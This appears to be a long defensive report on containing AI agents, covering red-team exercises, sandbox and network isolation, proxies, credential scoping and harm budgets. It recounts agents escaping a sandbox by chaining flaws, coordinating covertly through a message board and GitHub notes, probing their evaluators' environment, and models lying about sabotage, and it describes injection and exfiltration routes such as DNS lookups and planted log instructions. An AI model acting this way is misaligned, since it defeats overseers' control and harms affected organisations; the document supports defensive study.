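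At Organisation B, the more instructive case, defenders cut off the initial attack so quickly that the team had to switch to what CISA called an "assume breach" model. The trusted agents ran the testers' program on an ordinary machine to recreate the access the team would have had if nobody had caught it. The testers then found a password stored in plain text for an account with far too many privileges. They took control of the domain, and Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) reports that they could retrieve every user's email from the public internet.

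Press accounts differ on how to score this exercise. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, treats Organisation B as having passed and describes the testers' follow-up attempts as foiled. That is fair to its detection but too generous about its containment, since in the CISA passage Starks quotes, the team moved from the granted machine to business systems and cloud resources before defenders caught it again. If the exercise had ended with the three isolated workstations, Organisation B would have received an excellent result without learning that one ordinary machine could give an attacker access to everybody's email.

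*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes one boundary that stopped the team. The machine on the edge of the industrial control network had no outbound internet access, so the testers' program could not contact its operators. The block gave defenders time, and they quarantined the machine. The cloud systems had no equivalent safeguard because neither organisation had a mature process for revoking stolen access tokens, the temporary passes that a service issues after login. An intruder could therefore have kept cloud access after defenders had cleaned the affected computers.

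Two organisations are too few to support conclusions about whole sectors, and these two differed in more than their detection. They do show that an organisation can be good at either detection or containment without being good at both.

### Paying strangers to start from a compromised process

Google runs an ongoing version of this exercise by paying outside researchers who report security flaws in Chrome. Some of the largest rewards are for attacks that start from a rendering process the researcher may assume is already compromised. The researcher has to show what that process can do to the rest of the browser or to data from other websites. When Chrome extended its isolation of websites in 2019, Google temporarily offered up to double the usual reward for flaws that let one site's data leak to another.

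In August 2024 Google raised its top reward for a single flaw to $250,000, for running code outside the sandbox. A researcher who does this without starting from a compromised rendering process can earn more, because Google adds the reward for compromising that process. Since each step has its own reward, someone who is good at escaping the sandbox can work on that alone. In 2025 Google paid the full $250,000 for one sandbox escape.

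The approach attracts people with skills that no single testing team has, and it costs little when they find nothing. But it requires a product that outsiders can run at home without harming anyone, so it is easier to apply to a browser than to a company's internal agent with access to payroll.

### What is public for AI agents

Karger and Schell complained in 1974 that managers of penetrated systems were very reluctant to release the details. Much the same is true of AI agents now, and the public material is mostly guidance and commitments. The most specific guidance is in OpenAI's enterprise guide, which lists eight classes of attack or failure and what a test should confirm for each.

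| Class | What can happen | What the test must confirm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | The agent changes records, sends information or otherwise leaves its task | Untrusted content cannot authorise sensitive actions |
| Tool misuse and excessive agency | Approved abilities combine into an effect nobody intended | Tool use and chains of actions stay within the task |
| Identity and delegation abuse | The agent acts under stolen or excessive authority | Login, delegation, limits on authority, protection against reused requests, and revocation all work |
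| Supply-chain compromise | A changed or compromised integration brings in unsafe behaviour | New abilities and updates get a proper review |
| Context and memory poisoning | A harmful influence persists across tasks or users | Stored context is isolated and reviewed, and cannot silently redirect sensitive actions |
| Sensitive-data disclosure | Protected information leaves its approved boundary | Limits on data access and external actions hold |
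| Runaway or cascading execution | Repeated actions disrupt services, run up costs or spread errors | Execution and delegation have limits that software enforces |
| Control and audit tampering | Someone weakens or bypasses the safeguards or the evidence | Controls keep working, and each action can be traced to whoever took it |

These exercises test the system around the model, so a tester can assume that the agent will obey a hidden instruction. OpenAI recommends keeping enough evidence to show both what the agent attempted and what happened, because a log of only completed actions would omit every attempt that a boundary stopped.

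For the customer-case agent, one exercise covers several classes. The tester tries to send the invented record out through the reply route, where a person has to approve it, and then to every other destination the agent can reach. If the record gets out, the organisers check whether anyone noticed. They then revoke the agent's access and check that passes issued earlier have stopped working, a step that both of CISA's organisations in 2026 were badly prepared for. The guide advises companies to rehearse their response before giving an agent broad autonomy, and the rehearsals should include a compromised tool or other capability and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

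OpenAI describes the eight classes as illustrative. The guide contains no test results and sets no pass mark, so two companies could both follow it and run exercises of very different difficulty.

In response to the July 2026 break-out, OpenAI announced in its August account that it was investing in automation that uses its models to test the isolation of its workloads and networks "continuously against simulated attacks". The plan of action in OpenAI's technical report on the incident also includes regular automated security testing and remediation. Continuous testing suits this setting because a software update or a new tool can open a path through the boundary the day after a yearly exercise ends.

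An assumed-breach exercise could also test a design goal from the August account. New network controls are meant to ensure that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. Organisers would give the tester complete control of one such service and see what else the tester could reach. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a package service that the sandbox was allowed to use. An exercise that began with that service already compromised might have exposed the danger even if nobody had found the flaws.

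METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents as it stood in July 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports gaps that METR found. By late August, OpenAI required monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model used tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by reward).

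### A person, a script or a model in the attacker's seat

Somebody or something has to play the compromised model, and the choice affects what the result means.

A scripted attacker works through a fixed list of forbidden actions. The fully compromised model in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* was close to this kind of attacker. A script takes little effort to run and does exactly the same thing each time, so if a test that passed on Monday fails on Tuesday, the system has changed. This makes scripts good at catching a repaired flaw that someone has accidentally reintroduced. But a script tests only what is on its list, and nobody had listed the flaws that mattered in July.

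Human testers can improvise. CISA's testers looked for whatever weaknesses each network had, used one organisation's email to check on its defenders, and deliberately made themselves easier to detect once they had learned all they could by staying hidden. People can also explain afterwards why a path looked promising, which helps whoever has to repair it. But they are slow and expensive, and a small team with a few weeks can't closely imitate a large number of agents. OpenAI found that the agents in the July incident divided up the work, with some looking for flaws and others for credentials, and passed discoveries between runs that were supposed to be separate.

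A capable model comes closest to matching the attacker's speed and persistence, but it may refuse to play the role. Some of the agents that came across the others' message board in July recognised the activity as hacking and refused to join in. OpenAI later found that running the models with the software and standing instructions of its ChatGPT product could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This restraint is desirable in a product, but it is a problem in a containment test, because repeating the exercise doesn't test the boundary if the model never tries to get out. Testers who use a model therefore have to count its serious attempts separately from its successes, and may need a version trained or instructed to try hard.

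People can choose the starting access and judge whether an outcome matters, while models search for paths and a script replays every path that either has found. The choice of attacker matters most for the search, because a weak attacker misses paths and makes the system look safer than it is.

### How far to believe a quiet result

Finding a way out proves that one exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the boundary is secure. The boundary may have held, or the testers may have run out of time, as CISA's did in the 2023 case, or lacked the skill. Karger and Schell, like Anderson, did not accept a failed attack by experts as proof of security. A report of an exercise that found no way out is more useful if it includes how long the testers had, what access they started with and how many serious attempts they made. Estimating risk from such counts takes repeated tests and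 some statistics.

The difficulty grows when the testers are less capable than the model they stand in for. OpenAI's validated sandbox had satisfied its testers, but agents then chained together flaws the testers had not known about. A company can hire better testers, but even the best human team may not be good enough if the company's newest model is the strongest attacker available.

The leg-up partly solves this problem. If the testers cannot break a boundary, the organisers can open it for them and have them start again on the other side. The exercise then shows what would follow if a cleverer attacker got through. Organisers can do this at every layer except the last. Only the harm itself lies beyond that layer, so confidence in it has to rest on its design or on there being little of value within reach.

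An exercise that tells a real, capable model to attack a boundary can let the model escape if that boundary is the only thing between it and the internet. The July incident began in a similar way, as an evaluation of how well models could exploit software. The models ran with reduced safeguards so that the evaluators could see their full abilities, and without the monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere.

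The boundary under test therefore needs a second boundary around it that the model is not asked to attack. Using invented records, and credentials that work nowhere else, limits the damage if both boundaries fail. Someone with the authority to stop the run must also watch it. OpenAI now expects its responders to pause an activity after the most severe kind of alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That judgement is harder during an exercise, because alerts are expected and the responders have to find out quickly whether the model is still attacking only its assigned targets.

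## Isolating the model from machines and networks

An agent's commands have to run on some computer, and anything they share with other programs on that computer is a possible way out. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who lets someone else's program process confidential data. The customer can already stop the program from opening other files, but it is harder to stop it from passing its owner the data it legitimately receives. The customer can at least see wrong answers, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

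### The confinement problem

Some leaks are easy to foresee, such as the program saving the data in a file that its owner can read or sending the owner a message. Other leaks use things that nobody built for communication. If the owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, the program can encode data in the amount charged. It can also vary how heavily it uses the machine while a second program measures the changes in speed. Lampson called paths of this last kind covert channels. Interference from other programs slows such a channel but does not close it, because a suitable code will get the message through as long as the program has any effect on the machine.

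A program that never called any other program could not leak, but it could hardly do anything, since even reading from a disk involves the operating system. Lampson therefore proposed a weaker rule, called transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. The operating system has to be trusted, so its designers must find and block every channel through it. Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for even a moderately complex system.

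If blocking a covert channel costs too much, the customer can limit its capacity instead. A channel that carries one bit per second can leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes, but would need about 250,000 years to leak a terabyte. Limiting capacity therefore protects large secrets, such as a model's weights, much better than small ones, such as passwords.

### What each kind of sandbox shares

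The kernel, the core of the operating system, is the most important thing that programs on one machine share. Programs request files, memory and network connections from it through system calls. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything that runs on it. The table lists the main kinds of isolation, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Isolation | What the agent's code still shares | What a flaw there could expose | Main cost |
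| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating-system restrictions | The host's kernel and any permitted folders | The whole machine | Very little speed |
| Container | The host's kernel | The host and its other containers | Little speed, but careful setup |
| Intermediate kernel | A small part of the host's kernel, behind a substitute | The host, if the substitute also fails | Much slower file handling in some programs |
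| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, simulated devices and physical hardware | The host and its other virtual machines | Start-up time, fixed memory and missing features |
| Separate hardware | Networks and management tools | Whatever those can reach | A whole machine for one purpose |
| Disconnection from networks | People and storage devices that carry data across | Whatever they carry | No downloads or remote services |

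An operating-system sandbox limits which folders a command can read or change. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a free tool that does this on Linux and macOS with hardly any loss of speed. The commands still run beside the user's files, so allowing access to too many folders can be as damaging as a flaw in the kernel. NVIDIA recommends blocking changes to configuration files wherever they are, because programs outside the sandbox often act on them. After Anthropic added this kind of sandbox to Claude Code, requests for the user's permission fell by 84%, because the agent could work freely inside its limits.

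A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files, the network and the other running programs, but those programs still use the host's kernel. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* gives the example of a flaw in how the kernel reads a malformed network packet, which would affect every container on the machine. The strength of the isolation also depends on the container's settings. METR's *Isolation Levels*, part of the documentation for its evaluation platform, describes a standard level that usually runs tasks in ordinary containers. The agent has the administrator account inside its container but lacks the privilege that most container escapes need.

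gVisor puts a substitute kernel, itself an ordinary program, between the container and the real kernel. The substitute handles most system calls itself, so an attacker would have to break it first and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. Anthropic reports that pure calculation runs at about normal speed and simple system calls take about twice as long, while programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. gVisor can also mislead testers. It imitates some sensitive controls that look open from inside but have no effect on the host, so METR tells evaluators to count an escape only if the agent reached the host.

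A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides the physical machine, called the host, among several virtual machines. An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel is still inside that virtual machine, but a flaw in the hypervisor or the simulated devices could expose the host. For this reason, Anthropic warns that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor.

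Virtual machines can start quickly. Firecracker, a stripped-down design, boots in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. The controls around a virtual machine can add more overhead than the machine itself. On half a processor, one of METR's more restricted virtual machines started about 35 programs a second when it ran them one after another and each had to wait for the system to record its start. Without that wait, it started about 410 a second. The difference disappeared when 64 such sequences ran at once.

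Isolation can also make a product less reliable. Anthropic originally ran the whole of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine on the user's computer. Any failure during the virtual machine's start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the loop that runs the agent out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help find the fault when the virtual machine failed.

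None of METR's stronger sandboxes can give a program access to a graphics processor (GPU), which most AI training uses, so an agent that does AI research is likely to need the hardware that is hardest to isolate. With special permission, a task that needs a GPU can run in an ordinary container, which has no boundary between the task and the host's kernel. If the task also runs untrusted code, METR advises either compensating with measures such as blocking internet access or monitoring more closely, or using dedicated infrastructure.

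### Separate and disconnected machines

A physically separate machine has its own processor and memory as well as its own kernel. An agent on it cannot use Spectre to read another machine's memory, or signal to a program on another machine by varying the load on a shared processor. The network is still a possible route to other machines, as are the tools administrators use to manage them. If the same tools control the agent's machine and the payroll server, a flaw in them could expose both.

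Disconnecting the machine removes the network path, but people still have to bring software in and take results out, and the results can carry hidden data just as Lampson's bill could. An agent on a fully disconnected machine also cannot use a model hosted elsewhere, so the operator has to bring the weights inside, close to the code most likely to attack them.

A common compromise is to disconnect only the sandbox, where the commands run, from the network. The harness still sends commands into the sandbox and collects the output. By default, METR's strict virtual machines on Amazon's cloud have no network card if the task needs no network.

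A sandboxed agent may still reach the internet through web search or code execution tools that some model providers run on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules do not apply. METR advises evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access.

### Controlling outgoing traffic

Many tasks need some network access, for example to download software. The usual approach is to block all outbound traffic except to approved destinations. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a sandbox that starts with access only to the other containers in its task and to an internal name-lookup service. At the strict level, whoever sets up the evaluation decides which other hosts the sandbox may reach. If they permit none, a task that requests internet access fails to start.

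A list of permitted destinations controls where data goes, but not what happens to it there. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service, so that address was on its list. An outside report showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on the same service. The proxy, the program that relays permitted traffic, checked the destination and let the upload through. Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain gives the agent access to every function available through it, and changed the product so that only requests carrying the session's own token could reach the service.

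METR's proxy is stricter about what a request can do. A sandbox can normally fetch data from a named host but cannot put more than one byte in the body of a request. For example, it can copy a project from GitHub, a code-sharing site, but cannot upload changes. METR acknowledges that a sandbox can still send data out in the web address of a download request.

Data can also leak through DNS lookups, which turn a name into a numerical address. One of the eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* used them to send secrets out of a developer's machine. In METR's two most restricted networks, lookups of outside names return a placeholder instead of the real address.

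### Why the proxy has to be trusted

If all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, the proxy enforces the network policy, so it is part of the trusted computing base. A flaw in it could give every sandbox behind it access to the internet, however secure the virtual machines are.

The proxy also needs enough information to decide which connections to allow. Most web traffic is encrypted, and by default the proxy in Anthropic's free sandbox tool relies on the destination name that the program supplies. A program that supplies a false name may therefore be able to reach a host that is not on the list. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can check more, but it then has access to everything the agent sends, and each sandbox has to accept the proxy's security certificate. Some programs do not work with such a proxy. Operators often give the proxy passwords and keys to add to requests, which keeps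 them out of the sandbox but makes the proxy a more valuable target.

A proxy like this is hard to keep as small as Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be. METR's proxy has to convert web addresses to a standard form before checking them, because two spellings can lead to the same page. It also has to remove extra instructions that some servers would follow instead of the visible address. Anthropic found that the established hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor in its products had been dependable, but that the proxy it had built itself had failed.

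Where the proxy runs also matters. METR runs its proxies outside the virtual machine, where code that takes it over cannot alter them. Anthropic put the new token check inside Cowork's virtual machine, closer to the code it guards against, because only the virtual machine knows which token belongs to the session. Anthropic expects two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's design to survive an agent that gains full administrator rights inside the virtual machine.

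### Shared services as hidden links

Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to share as little machinery as possible applies to any service that several sandboxes can read and write, such as a database or a store of downloaded software. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, if the service is neither trusted nor confined, the sandboxes that use it are not confined either.

Agents can also be linked through a public website. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one cyber-security challenge many times with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. This is a security problem, and it also makes the results hard to interpret because the later agents had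 help from an earlier attempt.

Lampson held that a confined program must keep no memory from one use to the next. METR applies the same idea by giving each attempt a new container, disk and set of network rules, and destroying them afterwards. Making a shared service read-only stops agents from leaving anything in it for each other. If agents have to write to the service, the operator can give each sandbox its own copy, though this uses more storage and slows downloads. Lampson suggested private copies to stop one kind of leak through shared files.

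### Protecting the weights and the monitoring system

A sandbox limits what the agent's commands can reach, but the model's weights are normally on the separate servers that run the model. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere without the harness, the policy or the monitoring. The servers therefore need protection even if every sandbox works.

METR's platform blocks the most direct route from the sandbox to the model. A trusted program called the runner makes every request to the model from outside the sandbox, and the sandbox has neither the address of the service that handles those requests nor a key to it. This doesn't protect against a stolen administrator account or a flaw in the servers themselves, so the owner of the weights also has to restrict which people and programs can read them there.

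Model weights are large, so a limit on outgoing data makes them harder to copy out. Some of METR's virtual machines record all the data that crosses their boundary, and the system terminates a machine when its recording passes about 8 GiB. At that limit, moving a terabyte would take more than a hundred virtual machines. A similar limit is harder to set on servers that run a popular model, because they send out large amounts of legitimate text all day.

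The monitoring system also needs its own boundary, because an intruder may be able to alter its records, as the Multics evaluation showed. Two outside companies receive monitoring data from METR's platform, and at the strict level METR does not let evaluators add them to the list of named hosts. A sandbox with access to the whole internet can still reach them. METR keeps the proxy's log outside the sandbox. That log can lose entries, but the proxy keeps enforcing the rules when it does. METR's most heavily recorded virtual machines are designed to halt if they lose the record of a program starting, which protects the evidence at the risk of losing the work.

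Strong isolation can also prevent defenders from observing what happens inside it. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### A worked design on Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs containers across a cluster of machines. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that help run such clusters, for example by reading error logs and restarting services. Every control in the design must hold "if the agent is fully adversary-controlled". The trusted components are the cluster's central control software, the kernels of its machines, the identity system and the software that enforces policy. The model is untrusted, as is anything it reads and any code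 it writes.

| Layer | Main job |
| --- | --- |
| Identity | Give each agent its own identity, and no more authority than the user it acts for |
| Authorisation and admission | Check each change at the cluster itself, including its details |
| Execution isolation | Run generated code under gVisor or in a small virtual machine, with a new sandbox for each session |
| Network | Let the agent contact only the tool gateway, the model service and a name-lookup service |
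| Tool mediation | Check each tool request and its details at the gateway |
| Data and secrets | Keep secrets out of the model's context, and separate the agent that reads untrusted text from the agent that plans |
| Detection and response | Watch system calls and the cluster's records for unusual activity |

An eighth, governance layer covers human approval and spending limits across all seven.

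In the paper's first example, an attacker writes a message into a log, telling any agent that reads it to reduce the number of running copies of a shop's checkout service to zero. One agent reads the log and passes a summary to the planning agent as quoted data. If the planning agent still requests the change, the gateway rejects it, because its policy forbids setting the number to zero. The cluster has its own rule against the same change, in case someone has configured the gateway wrongly. The design includes both checks because the gateway has more information about the request, while the cluster handles every change, including any that an attacker might make by using a stolen key to go around the gateway.

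The second refusal works only if the cluster's rules also cover the separate tool servers, which make the changes in the full design and use their own accounts. The paper's list of components calls for rules that cover both the agents and the tool servers, but its sample rule applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster. An operator who copied only the sample could believe that there were two barriers when the cluster would let the tool server's request through.

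Podala Narasimha proposes switching off the upper layers to see whether the next one down prevents the harm by itself, a test that should catch this kind of mistake. The paper reports no such test, no red-team exercise and no measurements of speed, so its claim that an attack must defeat several independent barriers rests only on the design. The barriers may be less independent than they look, since one team could write the same mistaken assumption into both rules.

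The paper does not cover tampering with the model's training or weights, or the security of the servers that run the model. It lists risks that remain within its scope, including permitted actions done badly. Anything in the agent's context goes to the model provider, because the agent cannot work without that connection. The sample network rules also allow DNS lookups of any name, so an operator worried about leaks this way would have to tighten them.

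How much work it takes to isolate a model depends on the cloud provider. Google offers a managed sandbox for agents, and Microsoft offers a managed way to run containers in small virtual machines. Amazon's Kubernetes service had neither in late 2026, so its customers had to install and update an isolation system themselves.

### Choosing a sandbox and checking it before a run

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, summarises a protocol that classifies isolation along three axes. "Tooling" covers which tools the model can use and whether it can run code, "host" covers how well the sandbox prevents escapes to the machine underneath, and "network" covers which outside systems the agent can contact. The axes can vary separately, so a test of hacking skill might need a strongly isolated virtual machine, many tools and no internet access. Technical leads and the senior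 staff responsible for a test decide on its protections case by case. For high-risk tests, the toolkit provides virtual machines.

AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. This keeps Inspect separate from the agent's code, but Inspect still has to read what the sandbox returns. AISI warns that future agents might try to attack Inspect through that output, so Inspect is part of the trusted computing base too.

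A sandbox can also contain more information than its owner intends. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox that could initially reach only internal proxies for language models. They asked it to find out where it was and why. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred an employee's full name, and obtained a list of more than a thousand customised models, from which it reconstructed a history of AISI's research. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, and the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. Removing every clue may not help, because an unusually empty environment itself suggests a test.

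Evaluators therefore need to inspect each sandbox before a run, including the names and settings left inside it. METR's platform does not automatically probe for escapes or validate the configuration before a sensitive run. METR asks evaluators to read the network rules that the system will enforce, which can differ from those in the task's files, and to confirm that every destination is intentional, and it recommends doing one small run first. At the strict level, the platform will not start if one of its controls is missing, but if someone forgot to permit a destination, the only sign is a failed connection during the task.

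After agents in its July 2026 test acted against real people and organisations, AISI decided that staff must justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It also advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and to limit in advance how far it could go. AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended solution works, because in some of the July runs faulty instructions had led the agent to conclude it could solve the challenge only by going outside the intended scope.

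## Limiting authority and irreversible actions

A sandbox cannot contain an agent whose job is to change things outside the sandbox. An agent that pays invoices needs access to the payment system, and a virtual machine cannot distinguish a proper payment from an improper one. Containing such an agent has to involve limiting its authority, meaning which actions other systems will accept from it, on whose behalf and for how long.

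### How an agent gets and loses authority

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use its owner's login. It can then do everything the owner can, and its actions will be logged as the owner's. OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends giving each agent an identity separate from any employee's. That identity combines a list of the software behind the agent, the particular program running, the task and usually the session. Someone investigating an odd payment can then find out which agent made it, for whom and during which task.

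Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay an approved invoice. In the guide's scheme, the request creates a task token, a piece of data that other systems can verify. It records who asked, which running agent will do the work and what the work is for. To reach the payment system, the harness must exchange the token for a narrower credential, which works for one resource and one kind of action and soon expires. If the agent tries to exchange the invoice token for access to payroll, the service that issues credentials can refuse before the agent reaches the payroll system.

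Short-lived credentials help most against an attacker who steals them to use later. A stolen password may work for months, while a ten-minute token soon becomes useless. An attacker who still controls the agent can keep requesting new tokens, so each token must also be limited to a narrow task.

Long-lived secrets, such as passwords, should stay out of the model's context because a model can repeat anything it has read. A separate credential manager can hold them and issue temporary tokens. The model then cannot reveal a password, but it can still misuse the access that the password provides, because trusted software will carry out any request that the policy allows.

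Permission to use a service should not cover everything the service can do. Searching a company's support tickets carries much less risk than deleting them, though one connection may offer both. An update may also give a read-only tool a function for writing data, and OpenAI advises blocking new functions until the tool's owner has reviewed them.

If a legitimate task needs more than its original permissions, the agent should pause until the request is decided, either by a person or under a policy. OpenAI prefers granting extra authority for a limited time to increasing it permanently, and recommends evaluating the task again after each approved exception. The temporary authority expires when the task ends. Withdrawing authority in an emergency takes more work, because tokens already issued may remain valid.

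### The coding agent before and after controls

In OpenAI's coding agent example, the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The example shows how much the guide's three measures of risk can change. The guide does not apply them to this case, but they can be worked out from its description. The middle column of the table assumes that the agent has the developer's own login, that the developer may merge and release code, and that nothing restricts network traffic.

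| Measure | With the developer's login | With the guide's controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reachable surface | Every repository and service the developer can use, and any internet address | One repository, the approved tests, draft proposals and approved network destinations |
| Effective blast radius | Harmful code in production, and theft of any code or keys the developer can read | Wasted time, a harmful proposal that a reviewer might accept, and disclosure of this repository's code through an approved destination |
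| Maximum completed effect | A release containing the unapproved component, with the security test switched off | A draft proposal, or the disclosure if an approved destination can receive the code |

The largest change comes from letting the agent propose a fix but not merge it. Repository rules separately block the unapproved component and the change to the security test, so a careless reviewer cannot let them through. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A rule inside the repository applies to every change, including one that bypasses the harness.

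Permission to run the approved tests also lets the agent run code it wrote, because it can edit the program being tested. The tests therefore need their own sandbox, with no release keys in it.

The reviewer's decision is now the independent check that keeps the fix out of production. If the company automatically releases every change a reviewer accepts, a reviewer who accepts a draft without paying attention could still release it.

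### A budget for potential harm

The coding agent makes one proposal and stops, but other agents take hundreds of small actions in a session and hand parts of the work to sub-agents. For those agents, a limit on each action does not limit the total harm. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a budget for the potential harm in a session. Trusted software outside the model tracks the running total and checks it against the budget before every action.

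Each resource *r* has a score from 0 to 1, written blast(*r*), for the harm that could come from using it. Each agent *p* has a ceiling, and the software records how much of it the session has spent. The agent's maximal blast radius, BR(*p*), is the set of resources it can still use:

BR(*p*) = R(*p*) ∩ { *r* : blast(*r*) ≤ ceiling(*p*) − spent(*p*) }

R(*p*) is the set of resources the agent has permission to use, and ∩ means a resource must be in both sets. To use a resource, the agent therefore needs permission for it and enough budget left to cover its score.

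Suppose the ceiling is 0.5 and the agent has used 0.3. It has 0.2 left, so the software refuses to let it use a shared team document, which has a weight of 0.4 in Muruaga's illustrative scores. The agent could have used that document at the start of the session, when it had the full 0.5. It can still change a calendar entry (0.14), but it could never have used the production database (0.88).

The limit in this example can also block legitimate work. If every change to a calendar entry uses 0.14 of the budget, an agent with a fresh budget of 0.5 can make three changes before it has to stop. Somebody who wants a week of meetings moved will need a higher limit, which may again allow the agent to act on the team document.

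#### Why delegation cannot enlarge the budget

Muruaga proves that an agent cannot gain permissions or budget by delegating work to a sub-agent. The software gives the sub-agent only those permissions that both its parent and its own role allow. The sub-agent's budget ceiling cannot be higher than its parent's, and everything the parent has already spent counts against that ceiling from the start, so the sub-agent never starts with more budget than its parent has left. The same reasoning applies to every further delegation.

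The theorem allows the ceiling to stay the same at each step, but Muruaga's default settings cut it to 70% of the parent's. In the example, a sub-agent would have a ceiling of 0.35. With 0.3 already used, it would have only 0.05 left, which is not enough to change even one calendar entry.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) restricts delegation in a similar way. An agent has only the permissions held by everyone above it in the delegation chain, and each permission expires. A prototype of the policy engine applied the rule correctly in every trial, within a few microseconds, but Tallam leaves a full test with live agents to later work.

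Muruaga's proof compares each agent with the one above it in a single chain. It does not show that several sub-agents running in parallel will together stay within their parent's budget. If five sub-agents each started with 0.2 of budget left, they could spend 1.0 between them unless the software charged them all to one account.

#### Who sets the scores

The organisation that deploys the agents must set the scores. Muruaga suggests a weighted sum, with 40% for how many people or systems the resource affects, 40% for how hard the harm is to reverse and 20% for how sensitive the data is. A customer's personal record gets 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0 on these factors, for a total of 0.72. Sending an external email scores 0.78, largely because it can't be unsent. The ceiling for a task comes from the organisation's analysis of how much a failure in that kind of task would hurt the business.

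These judgements are the weak point because the proof holds even if they are wrong. It requires only that everyone in the chain use the same scores and that ceilings never rise. If someone mistakenly scored the production database at 0.1, the proof would still hold, and an agent with 0.2 left and the right permission could use the database.

Careful people could also disagree about the weights. With Muruaga's weights, the production database scores 0.88, well above the customer record. A company that agreed with Muruaga about the facts but gave sensitivity 60% of the weight, and the other two factors 20% each, would reverse the order, scoring the database at 0.84 and the customer record at 0.86. Muruaga offers the scores as illustrations and has no data from live deployments to check them against.

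The full budget includes a separate limit on irreversible effects, which takes less judgement to set. A company can allow an agent two bank transfers per session without agreeing on how to score a transfer. In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent with a limit of two transfers attempted a third, and the software blocked it.

Muruaga also tested the wider system against a compromised model, by inserting an attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The system checks, among other things, whether each action fits the user's declared task. Destructive attacks succeeded 38.6% of the time without the defence and 4.0% with it. For attacks that tampered with things such as calendars and scheduled payments, the rate fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Eighteen attacks got through in 609 cases, and 14 of those used a kind of action that the legitimate task also needed.

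Those results provide little evidence about the budget itself, because Muruaga credits other checks, including the one for fit with the task, with blocking the attacks. The evidence for the budget is the proof and a set of scenarios that Muruaga wrote, all of which gave the expected result.

### Treating the agent as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, June 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that the US government should extend its insider-risk programmes to AI models. An insider, as usually defined, has authorised access and does harm with it, on purpose or by accident. Models now have such access. The US military runs them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. Most of the existing rules refer to "a person" or to personnel, so they may not cover models.

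The evidence that models would do such harm comes mainly from experiments in which models have sabotaged tasks, leaked information and lied about what they did. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that behaves this way in an adversarial test will not necessarily do so in deployment.

#### Separation of duties and two-person approval

In one of the memorandum's human cases, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco used legitimate administrative access to deny the city control over parts of its own network. Separation of duties is meant to prevent this by dividing a sensitive process so that no one person can complete it. In an accounts department, for example, the employee who adds a new supplier cannot also pay that supplier. Two-person approval is stricter because two people must agree to the same action before it happens. Both are versions of the two keys that Saltzer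 and Schroeder recommended.

Authority can be divided by controlling which tools an agent can use. An agent may prepare a payment that only a person can release, just as the coding agent may propose a change but not merge it. Tallam divides authority within a single session, using rules that stop an agent from combining two permissions that are dangerous together.

The memorandum concentrates on vetting and monitoring. It recommends testing each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, watching it continuously, blocking harmful actions promptly and defining in advance which behaviour will lead to a model losing access. Dividing authority is a useful addition because it still works when monitoring misses something.

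#### Where the comparison fails

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. This is a reasonable description of the harm, since a leaked document does the same damage whoever leaked it, but the remedies for human insiders work less well on models.

Insider programmes often assume that there is time to intervene. One measure in the memorandum is to engage with employees who seem to be on the path to a harmful act, which could take managers and colleagues weeks. An agent could go from the first warning sign to the finished act in seconds. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a lapsing subscription. OpenAI says an employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone, while conventional software would stop because no rule covered the case.

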